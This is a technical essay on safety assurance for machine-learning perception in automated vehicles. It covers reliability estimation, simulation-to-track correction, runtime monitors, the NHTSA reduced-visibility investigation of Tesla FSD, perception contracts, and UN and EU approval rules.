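Broad classes such as "low sun" can hide large differences. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply essentially the same formula to much smaller groups. They divide the possible inputs into tiny cells, each with inputs so alike that they should share the same correct label. They estimate how often each cell will occur in use, and slightly alter inputs within it to see how often the network misclassifies them. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding the products gives the probability that the network will misclassify a random input.

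The first test used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. With every cell counted equally, the error probability was 0.0030. Weighting each cell by how often points fell in it raised the probability to 0.0049, because the network made its errors where points were most common.

The published upper limit on that figure, 0.0049, needs checking. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives about 0.0088 with the variance the paper lists. Either the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations, or the true limit is nearly twice the published one.

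Camera images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers and estimate frequencies from the compressed data. They test a random sample of the cells around images they already have. A condition missing from the collected images therefore affects neither the estimate nor its stated uncertainty.

In the small example with points, the method includes empty cells, but it has to estimate their correct labels by sampling inputs from each cell and taking the network's most frequent answer. If glare made a network label every pedestrian as background, the method would treat "background" as correct and record no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the network performs this badly would need to be detected another way or labelled by humans.

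The method was applied to two robots, one simulated and one real. The simulated robot followed an underwater route through a virtual wave tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Its network had learned from images of a larger virtual pool, and the method compressed each image from nearly 200,000 values to eight. The real robot was wheeled and recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Extra training meant to make its network more robust cut its average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and the analysis showed that such training could make the network less reliable overall.

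In both trials, the estimates stabilized as the researchers sampled more cells. They could still be wrong, because the trials did not compare them with failures counted in later operation. The method also covers only the classification of single inputs. Turning its result into a miss rate per encounter would require a model of how errors persist from frame to frame, as they do in glare.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

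Testers can also use a small number of real tests to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Suppose they simulate 10,000 low-sun encounters, and the software misses the person in 0.5 per cent of them. They recreate 200 of these, chosen at random, on a track. In those 200, the software missed one person in simulation and ten on the track, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected miss rate of 5 per cent.

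The margin of error on that result is about 2.9 points either way. The 200 real tests alone would have given a margin of 3.0 points, so the 10,000 simulated encounters have added almost nothing. They would help more if the simulator failed on the same encounters as the real system, which matters more here than a high pass rate. If eight of the ten real misses had also occurred in simulation, and the simulated miss rate were 4 per cent, the corrected rate would again be 5 per cent but the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points.

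The GoMentum results show why testers must recheck passes as well as failures. About 2 per cent of the simulated cases were unsafe, and 62.5 per cent of track runs from such cases were unsafe too. Of the runs from safe cases, 6.7 per cent were unsafe. Applying these rates to all the simulated cases gives:

0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 ≈ 0.078

On these figures, nearly 8 per cent of the cases would be unsafe on the track instead of 2 per cent, and more than four fifths of those would have passed in simulation. The real proportion is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose some safe cases close to unsafe ones. A random sample of the simulated passes would have avoided that problem.

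The correction is valid only for the mix of encounters testers sampled from. They can't use an error measured in low sun on dry roads to correct a simulation of low sun on wet roads, and they have no simulated or real results to compare for an unlisted condition.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods update a starting belief with new evidence, but an assessor can rarely justify a detailed starting belief about a miss rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a small part of that belief and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest.

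Suppose simulation and track tests leave an assessor 90 per cent confident that the low-sun miss rate is at most 0.005. In operation, the software then detects everyone in 100 low-sun encounters. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most 0.02. The method puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 0.005, the worst rate it allows, and the other 10 per cent just above 0.02, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing unnoticed. The confidence after n encounters without a miss is then at least:

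θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, a = 0.005, b = 0.02 and n = 100, this is about 98 per cent. The ordinary calculation, which gives no credit for earlier stages, yields 87 per cent. If the assessor had started with only 50 per cent confidence, the first figure would be 82 per cent.

The source of the starting confidence therefore matters a great deal. Dong and colleagues note that their earlier Bayesian method could use knowledge about a robot's components but included no way to obtain it, and they offer the cell method as a source. If that knowledge comes from a simulator that doesn't model lens flare, the 90 per cent confidence is unfounded.

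In the opening example, operation would probably expose the mistake, because with a true miss rate of 0.05, the chance of 100 low-sun encounters without a miss is only 0.6 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the same fixed miss rate applies to all 100 encounters and to future ones. If none of the 100 took place on a wet road, the passes are not evidence about low sun on wet roads, but the formula still gives the same result.

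### Conditions nobody listed

All these methods work on a list of conditions, or on a sample that stands in for one. Conditions outside the list or sample add a term p(u)·r(u) to the overall miss rate, where u stands for all of them together. If one encounter in 1,000 happens under such conditions and the software might miss every person in those encounters, this term could be as large as 0.001, which is more than the total R of 0.00068 in the opening example.

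Supporters of staged testing can point out that failures on the track lead to new simulated scenarios, and unexpected cases in operation become new classes. Simulation can also reveal problems that nobody scripted. Liu and colleagues found in simulated traffic that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. On this view, every stage reduces what is unknown, and a safety case can become sound without ever being complete, as in other branches of engineering.

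The objection is that a simulator can only recombine what its builders put into it. Liu and colleagues varied the traffic but not the weather, so their search could not have produced the smoke that hid a fire scene from the Zoox taxi in Las Vegas. Passing more tests in listed classes reduces uncertainty about those classes but does not change p(u) or r(u).

Operation does allow engineers to estimate p(u), the chance that the next encounter will involve a new kind of condition. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has had 100,000 encounters and seen 40 kinds of condition only once, p(u) is about 40/100,000, or 0.0004. Zoox found no other event like the one in Las Vegas, so heavy smoke might count as a kind of condition seen only once.

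If the software missed every person in new conditions, those misses would add 0.0004 to R. To lower that to 0.0001, the fleet would need roughly a million encounters in which at most 100 conditions appeared only once.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide conditions, since splitting "fog" into ten kinds creates more conditions that appear only once. Engineers also have to notice that a condition is new, which is difficult if the software detected nothing unusual. The encounters must also be typical of future ones, so a count from summer in Phoenix doesn't apply to winter in Boston.

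Evidence from simulation and tracks can support a sound argument about listed conditions, provided that testers have measured the gap between stages for each class. It cannot bound what happens in unlisted conditions, which can be estimated only from operation. A developer can, however, decide beforehand how many people encounter the machine while its engineers are still learning what happens in those conditions. A fleet with a 0.0004 chance of a new condition per encounter would meet about four in 10,000 encounters, but these could occur together. For example, a dust storm could put every car in the city into the same unfamiliar condition within minutes.

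### What a gate should contain

A defensible gate expresses these points as written limits set before testing starts. For example, the gate between track tests and supervised driving on public roads should list, for each class of conditions the cars will meet, the number of encounters tested, the number of misses and the resulting upper limit on the miss rate. An average over all classes is not enough. If there are no results for low sun on wet roads, the cars should not drive themselves in those conditions.

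The gate also needs a measured gap between simulation and reality for each class. The developer could be required to pick at random 149 low-sun tests that were passed in simulation and repeat them on the track. If none fails, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of such tests would fail in reality. Neither the GoMentum simulator nor the small-car simulator would have met that requirement.

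The gate should also limit exposure. Suppose the track results put the low-sun miss rate below 1 per cent and the gate permits 100 low-sun encounters with a safety driver. The software should miss at most one person on average. If the driver fails to correct one miss in 20, the expected number of uncorrected misses is at most 0.05. The track results give no miss rate for unlisted conditions, and the gate should therefore cap the total number of encounters and the number of cars on the road in the same area at once.

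Dynamic certification allows a system to return to an earlier stage, but somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger the return. One possible rule is to withdraw permission to operate in low sun after three misses in the 100 encounters. If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, which is acceptable, the rule has an 8 per cent chance of sending the system back. If the rate is 5 per cent, as in the opening example, the chance is 88 per cent. A collision, or a miss that the safety driver failed to correct, should send the system back at once.

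The cause of the misses determines how far back in testing the system has to go. If the track dummy was easier to detect than real pedestrians, the developer can return to the track with a better dummy. If the simulator left out lens flare, every simulated pass in low sun no longer counts, and testing for low sun has to restart from the first stage. A condition that nobody had listed also starts at the first stage, and the cars don't drive in it until it has its own test results.

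## Monitoring and retesting after approval

A gate can bar cars from driving in low sun on wet roads only if each car can detect those conditions. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether conditions and detections are still within the tested range. If either falls outside it, the monitor triggers a fallback, a safe action such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a driver.

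In the three-condition example, low sun contributed 0.0005 to the overall miss rate R of 0.00068. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of low-sun encounters and the car switches to its fallback in time. If the monitor also detects 90 per cent of the low-sun encounters in which the network would have missed someone, low sun's contribution drops to 0.00005 and R falls to 0.00023.

The network misses people in 5 per cent of low-sun encounters, and the monitor fails to detect 10 per cent of low-sun encounters. If the worst glare causes both failures, the monitor could overlook every encounter in which the network misses someone. R would then stay at 0.00068, even though the monitor detected 90 per cent of low-sun encounters.

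False alarms add a cost. If the monitor also triggers in 2 per cent of all other encounters, the share that ends in a fallback is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

More than two thirds of those fallbacks are unnecessary. Even in the favourable case, the car makes about 64 fallbacks for each miss it prevents. If one fallback in 64 caused a crash as serious as hitting the pedestrian, for example because a lorry ran into the stopped car, the monitor would have no net benefit.

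Slowing down is a less disruptive fallback than stopping. In the simulated wet-road test, lens flare delayed detection until the pedestrian was 30 metres away, too late to stop. If the car had slowed from 50 to 30 km/h when the glare began, it would have needed only 16 metres to stop. Slowing also avoids blocking the road, which matters when a dust storm triggers the monitors of a whole fleet at once.

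### What monitors check

| Monitor | Input | Raises an alarm when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct condition measurement | rain, light and visibility sensors, or the time and the car's heading | a reading passes a fixed limit | overlooks effects it does not measure, such as sun reflected off a wet road |
| Sensor self-check | the sensor's own image or echoes | part of the image stays fixed or blurred, or echoes stop | light dirt or a small tilt stays below the alarm level |
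| Detector of unfamiliar input | the image, or values inside the network | the input differs too much from the training data, or the output is too unstable | glare hides a person and leaves an ordinary-looking empty road |
| Consistency check | two sensors, or successive frames | the sensors disagree, or an object vanishes | both sensors miss the same person |

The error rate of direct measurement depends on the alarm limit and the place. On the Osnabrück test stand, one lidar responded far outside its set zone when visibility fell below 200 metres. That would be a sensible limit for this lidar, although the team did not test it as an alarm. The software can also calculate when a low sun is in front of the camera, but if buildings or clouds block the sun half of those times, half the alarms are false.

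IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), a white paper by two associations of vehicle-testing bodies, provides evidence on self-checks in lane-keeping cameras. In tests with dirt on the windscreen in front of the camera, the system sometimes switched off without an audible warning, and the car left its lane in a bend. The malfunction light came on only after the testers added more dirt. A stone chip 6 to 9 millimetres wide also caused shutdowns without warning. A camera whose calibration was off, but still within the manufacturer's tolerance, made the car pull strongly to one side during the first ten minutes of driving.

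The study behind these findings estimated that lane-keeping faults cars fail to flag would cause about 790,000 "risk events" in the EU in 2029, with a range of about 230,000 to 2.3 million. A risk event is not necessarily a crash. The estimate leaves out electrical ageing for lack of data, and it gives no detection rate because it does not count the faults that self-checks catch.

Researchers have measured the error rates of detectors for unfamiliar input, though in small research systems. SMIRK's anomaly detector removed 93 per cent of false detections within 80 metres, but it also rejected nearly 2 per cent of the people that the first network had correctly detected, and SMIRK then ignored them. A monitor should instead make the car more cautious when the car meets something unfamiliar.

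Stocco and colleagues used an instability measure to choose which tests to run on the real track, not as an alarm during driving. It flagged 84 per cent of the laps that went on to fail there and 34 per cent of those that succeeded. If an alarm used during driving had the same false-alarm rate in the three-condition example, about a third of all encounters would end in a fallback.

A consistency check between two sensors is less useful the more often they fail together. For example, a camera might miss 27 per cent of objects in rain at night and a lidar 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the lidar detects 90 per cent of the objects that the camera misses, and the disagreement raises an alarm. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, that share drops to 75 per cent. Lidar echoes from rain or fog also cause disagreements, so false alarms are likely to increase in the same weather.

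### Why the monitor needs testing in stages

A monitor is often a trained network itself, and its developers have to measure its errors in each condition class. A simulator that leaves out lens flare can't adequately test a glare monitor or a pedestrian detector's performance in glare.

It takes little testing to show that the monitor detects low sun in general. If it raises the alarm in all 29 of 29 independent low-sun encounters, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it overlooks fewer than 10 per cent of such encounters. But the safety benefit depends on whether it raises the alarm when the network would have missed the person. If the network misses the person in 5 per cent of low-sun encounters, testers need about 580 of them to collect 29 misses. If low sun occurs in 1 per cent of all encounters, that requires about 58,000 encounters in total. Testers can collect the 29 misses sooner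 on a track by choosing clothing and sun angles that make the network miss the person.

The tests must also measure how early the alarm comes. Suppose a driver needs four seconds to look up and take over at 100 km/h. The car travels 111 metres in that time and another 64 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so the alarm must come at least 175 metres before an obstacle. A correct alarm at 100 metres would be too late, because the car would reach the obstacle before the driver took over.

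### The Tesla reduced-visibility investigation

Late warnings are central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", to detect when the cameras' view became too poor and alert the driver.

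NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions include glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Checking detections for consistency over time could catch the lost vehicles but not the ones FSD never detected.

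Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Those nine exclude every encounter in which the original monitor worked, so three in nine is not the rate at which the updated monitor detects dangerous conditions. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

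In April 2025 Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means that the network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed image, those values could preserve detail that processing would discard, but they could not restore detail in saturated pixels.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, the updated monitor and six more recent incidents that may be related. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which are close to a specification for testing a monitor. The agency asked for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, the alarm thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. It also asked how long the system takes to alert the driver after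 an obscuring condition comes into view, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

Several requests concern Tesla's design choices. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks what testing supported the change. NHTSA also requests all material related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted in reply to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Electrek (2026) interprets this request as targeting Tesla's decision to remove radar. Radar works well in fog and glare, but the document's title alone does not establish what Tesla knew when it made that decision.

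NHTSA also asked which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates increased missed detections. Developers face pressure to reduce both errors. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected deceleration. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce such complaints, but the monitor would then miss more fog and glare.

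Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still active after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. If he was asleep, a visual alert without a chime could not have served as a fallback.

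### Perception contracts

When perception is uncertain, the software can adjust its driving to the size of the likely error as well as raise an alarm. Before it can make this adjustment, its developers must work out how large an error the car can tolerate, a limit they set out in a perception contract.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h on a dry road brakes as soon as the reported distance to a stationary obstacle falls to 30 metres. It needs 23 metres to stop, so it can tolerate either a 7-metre overestimate of the distance or a detection that comes half a second late (five frames at ten frames a second). On a wet road it needs 39 metres, so the same braking rule would fail even with perfect perception.

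Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define the contract as a function M. For each true state x, such as the car's position and its distance to the vehicle ahead, M(x) is a set of permitted perception outputs. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every listed environment, the network's actual output for state x lies within M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car within a chosen set of safe states.

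A car in operation does not have the true state, only an output y. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract and find all the states that could have produced that output:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The controller acts as if the riskiest state in this set were the true one. If the network reports a gap of 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 34, the car responds as it would to a gap of 22 metres.

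A Bayesian neural network estimated the set. Its weights are probability distributions, so repeated queries give a spread of answers. It learned from 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected over three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator under 20 weather settings. The test car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle, using one network to detect the vehicle and another to detect the lane. The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers.

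The car completed all 54 runs safely with perfect perception. With the networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the remaining 45 it left its lane or hit the other vehicle. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe, or 73 per cent. The corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception, a much smaller delay than stopping would cause.

The overall rate averages over large differences between controllers. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and six of 15 with the third. Its results also did not improve steadily as the fog and rain lightened. From the heaviest setting to the lightest, it rescued five, eight, five, six and nine of nine scenarios. A developer who tested only the second-heaviest setting and expected better results in lighter weather would have been wrong about the next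 two settings.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the true state always lies within the estimated set. The set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time in their test data, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to states outside it. The method also relies on experts to list the environmental factors that matter. If nobody listed smoke, for example, smoke could make the set wrong without any warning. All the tests ran in the same simulator that supplied the training data.

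### What a change does to earlier evidence

An estimated set of this kind describes the errors of one version of a network with one camera. When the network or camera changes, developers have to estimate the set again and recheck much of the other evidence. They can use the formula R = Σ p(c)·r(c) to help identify which evidence is still valid.

| Change | What it can alter | What may remain valid |
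|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | the miss rate r(c) in every class | frequencies p(c), the validated sensor model, braking tests |
| New camera | r(c) in every class, and the sensor model | frequencies p(c), braking tests |
| New region | frequencies p(c), and the list of classes | r(c) in classes that truly match |

Retraining a network on fog images can alter how it detects objects in low sun, because the network uses the same weights in both conditions. Retraining can also affect several products at once if they share a network. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 with a new vision network that its cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots share, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

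A new camera makes old recordings less useful, because replaying them tests the new system on images from the old sensor. The camera's setup can also change without the developer's involvement. For example, IAMTS and CITA list windscreen replacement with poor or no camera recalibration among the faults that self-checks may not detect.

When cars move to a new region, the software stays the same, but people's clothing, road surfaces and street lighting may differ, even within a class such as "lit night". The developer can first run the software there in shadow mode, where it doesn't control the car, to measure how often each class occurs and check whether the old classes still fit.

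Monitors need retesting too. A detector of unfamiliar input compares each image with the training data, so adding fog images to that data may stop it from raising an alarm that the car still needs. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had adjusted its monitor's thresholds after introducing photon-counting.

### Better on average, worse at night

An update can lower the overall miss rate while raising the rate in one condition class. Suppose a developer retrains the network in the three-condition example to cope better with low sun:

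| Condition class | Share of encounters | Old miss rate | New miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Lit night | 9% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| All | 100% | 0.00068 | 0.00057 |

The overall rate falls by about a sixth, but the miss rate at night doubles. In a city where 30 per cent of encounters happen at night and 69 per cent by day, the same update would raise R from 0.00087 to 0.00097. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when a training method improved one detector in rain at dusk but made it slightly worse in fog.

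In its release notes for version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in "critical intervention rate". Even if that overall figure is accurate, performance in glare or fog could still have declined.

### Full retesting, regression tests and agreed change plans

Full retesting treats the new version as a new system, so it requires no assumption about which abilities the update left unchanged. But it takes a lot of testing. With monthly updates, the 13,500 passes needed for the 45 combinations of conditions described earlier would become more than 160,000 a year.

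In a regression test, engineers run the old and new versions on the same encounters and look for any that the old version passed and the new one fails. Suppose the old version misses 50 people in 1,000 recorded low-sun encounters and the new one misses 45. The difference could come from 20 repaired failures and 15 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the test does not show an improvement. Engineers can still examine the 15 new failures individually.

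Regression tests are practical to repeat for every update, but developers may gradually fit the network to a fixed set of cases. The result also depends on how developers define a regression. Tesla often uses the word as a performance metric in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked the company to define it and say whether the definition has changed.

A change plan, agreed with the approval body before retraining begins, can combine the two methods. It might permit retraining if the camera and operational design domain (ODD) stay the same, and require regression tests in every class and fresh track tests in any class that the update targets or that shows new failures. It would also set a limit for each class, so that gains in low sun could not offset losses at night.

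The plan's main advantage is that the developer cannot choose the limits after seeing the results. But the plan can cover only foreseen changes, and an approval body might accept wording so vague that it allows almost any update. The permitted changes therefore need to be narrow. A new camera, or an extension of the ODD to heavy smoke, should fall outside the plan and require a return to simulation, with a new check of the sensor model before any result counts.

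## How road vehicles are approved

Approval law determines which tests a manufacturer must run, who checks the results and what must happen when the software changes. The newest rules are two instruments on automated driving that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, adopted on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) covers the same subject under a different treaty, whose members, including the United States and China, write the text into their own national law.

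### What the UN rules require

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), GTR 26 requires virtual, track and real-world tests and a safety case arguing that the system can perform the whole driving task. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. An audit checks the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and correcting faults.

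The authority can then run or witness confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. (In dynamic certification, "confirmatory testing" means supervised operation instead.) After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, promptly notify the authority of critical events and report wider trends at intervals.

Most of these duties concern how the manufacturer works. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair from Japan explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority can reject a weak argument about pedestrian detection, but the rules don't set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians for it to enforce.

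The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and authorities would not presume any one approach to be better. The approach can determine whether a system meets the benchmark. Suppose a careful driver overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 on average but one in 100 in low sun. A system that overlooks one in 200 in low sun has half the driver's miss rate in the same light but five times the driver's average rate.

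The drafters have not settled whether a car must treat animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question.

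### When the UN rules take effect

UN News reported in June that the rules should enter into force in roughly one month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a much later date for Regulation 185. The UN sent the notice to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, when the text was still a draft. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members object within six months, and according to the notice, it would enter into force on the day it is adopted.

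If too few members object, that date is about 30 January 2027. UN News mentioned a period of one month, which is close to the time between the June vote and the start of the objection period. Even after January, the regulation will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it.

GTR 26 has no objection period of this kind. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a favourable vote establishes a global regulation, and that each member should then start to incorporate all or part of it or explain in writing why it cannot. The June vote therefore established GTR 26, but manufacturers do not have to comply with it until a country adopts it. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that Canada will update its standards "in the coming years".

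Guidance on both texts will come later still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives November 2026 for WP.29's first discussion and March 2027 for possible adoption. Some countries wanted the guidance sooner, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance covers confirmatory tests and the thresholds for reporting critical events. Authorities may therefore receive their first applications before they have agreed how to handle either.

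### What the EU tests

The EU has had binding rules since 2022, and they are more specific about tests. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, as well as automated parking. Part 3 of its Annex III allows simulation, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also conduct or witness a list of physical tests, some on a track and some on the road, except those that do not apply to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

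The regulation sets these requirements for detecting people and for ignoring harmless objects:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | no collision, up to the system's maximum speed |
| Visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h | no collision, up to 60 km/h |
| Visible cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h | no collision, up to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hidden before crossing | speed at impact reduced by at least 20 km/h |
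| Object that is safe to drive over, such as a manhole lid | no emergency braking harder than 5 m/s² |

A car that brakes from 60 km/h and hits a hidden child at 40 km/h meets the fourth requirement, but the manufacturer must separately show that the system avoids reasonably foreseeable collisions.

Another rule determines when a car must avoid someone who enters its lane. The limit is a time to collision, measured at the moment of entry:

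TTC = v/(2a) + 0.1 + 0.3/2

Here v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration, which the regulation assumes is 6 m/s². The car has 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At 50 km/h the limit is 1.41 seconds. If the person enters more than that long before impact, the car must avoid the collision, provided the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A camera taking ten frames a second would record about seven frames in that time.

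The car must meet this limit "independently of environmental conditions". That makes sense for darkness, which does not lengthen the braking distance. But on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 2.6 seconds, and better detection cannot make up the difference.

The regulation does not specify the lighting or the number of runs for the pedestrian tests. The authority chooses the combinations of test parameters, which must give "sufficient test coverage", and the manufacturer must show "adequate robustness" of perception in bad weather. A single pass shows that the car can stop in the tested conditions, but it provides almost no evidence of reliability, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 95 per cent.

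The regulation suggests an overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day. Approval tests therefore cannot confirm that a vehicle meets the figure, but the figure can still guide the vehicle's design and safety case.

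### Conditions that nobody tested

The authority cannot test every combination of light, weather and road surface. For untested conditions that can occur within the ODD, the manufacturer must demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction "that the vehicle is safely controlled". The regulation repeats this duty for environmental conditions but does not specify what evidence would meet it.

Suppose the authority has witnessed tests in low sun on a dry road and in high sun on a wet one, and the ODD also includes low sun on wet roads. The manufacturer can argue that the car detects people early enough for its speed in all three conditions, without proving that the network detects them equally well in each. If bench tests and simulation put the shortest detection distance at 30 metres, a car with half a second of delay and braking of 3 m/s² can just stop in time from 43 km/h. To keep a margin of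 10 metres, it would have to slow to about 34 km/h. The regulation allows slowing down in this way, since it lists a lower maximum speed among the ways to respond to bad conditions.

The argument depends on the 30-metre figure. If the manufacturer has measured that distance in enough independent encounters, it has tested the condition after all. Otherwise the figure is an extrapolation, and the authority must decide whether the effects that limit detection in low sun on a wet road were present in the tests it relies on. Bench tests of lens flare and wet asphalt would help it decide, as would a simulator checked with the sun just inside and just outside the camera's view. Proofs like those of Ghalan and colleagues could cover intermediate glare, but so far they work only for small steering networks.

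The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Because it lists low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, a manufacturer should not be able to offset failures there with good results at noon. Whether this works largely depends on how finely the manufacturer divides its scenarios. If it treats "sunny" as one scenario, good results at noon can still offset the low-sun failures.

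The manufacturer can also exclude low sun on wet roads from the ODD. The system must then recognise when it is about to leave the ODD and bring the car to a safe stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The regulation lists conditions that the system must recognise, including rain, fog, time of day and light intensity. The list does not mention the direction of the sun or dirt on the lens, though it is not exhaustive. A manufacturer that excludes a condition must therefore show through tests that the runtime monitor recognises it, instead of showing that the pedestrian detector works in it.

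### Automated parking

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, adds requirements for cars that park themselves. It prepares for approval without a limit on registrations, which the earlier scheme capped at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type.

The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a maximum speed that suits the parking area. With half a second of delay and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 2 metres from 10 km/h. A low enough speed can therefore make up for late detection, so driving in untested lighting conditions is easier to justify in a car park than on a road.

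The manufacturer also declares a "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the stationary car and then at eight kinds of location on its path, such as behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. They also cover a sensor, and place objects with weak contrast or unusual reflectivity at random in the car's path.

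The definition is circular, because the system's own ability sets the size of the object used to test it. A manufacturer could declare a standing seven-year-old as the test object, and the basic tests would then not include a crawling toddler. Other provisions limit this problem by requiring the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path and by allowing the authority to add tests. The authority also sets the pass criteria, so it can directly demand a smaller object or repeated runs, but two authorities could therefore judge the same system differently.

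### Updates and reporting

Under the 2022 regulation, a manufacturer must notify the authority if it changes a component of the sensing system, such as a camera, or the way the component is installed. The authority then assesses the change.

The rule for software is less clear. Each approved version has an identification number, which the manufacturer must change when an update alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". A retrained network may still detect pedestrians, as the approval documents describe, but miss them at a different rate in every condition class. Unless the authority treats this as a change in function, it may not see new results for low sun or fog.

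The manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay. It has one month to report other urgent problems, such as driving outside the ODD, and must submit a yearly report showing that performance matches what the authority assessed before approval. It must also report a newly discovered type of scenario within a month if it has modified the system to remove an unreasonable risk. Heavy smoke like that in the Zoox case could fall under this rule. The list of reportable events does not include cases where the system overlooks a person but passes them without incident.

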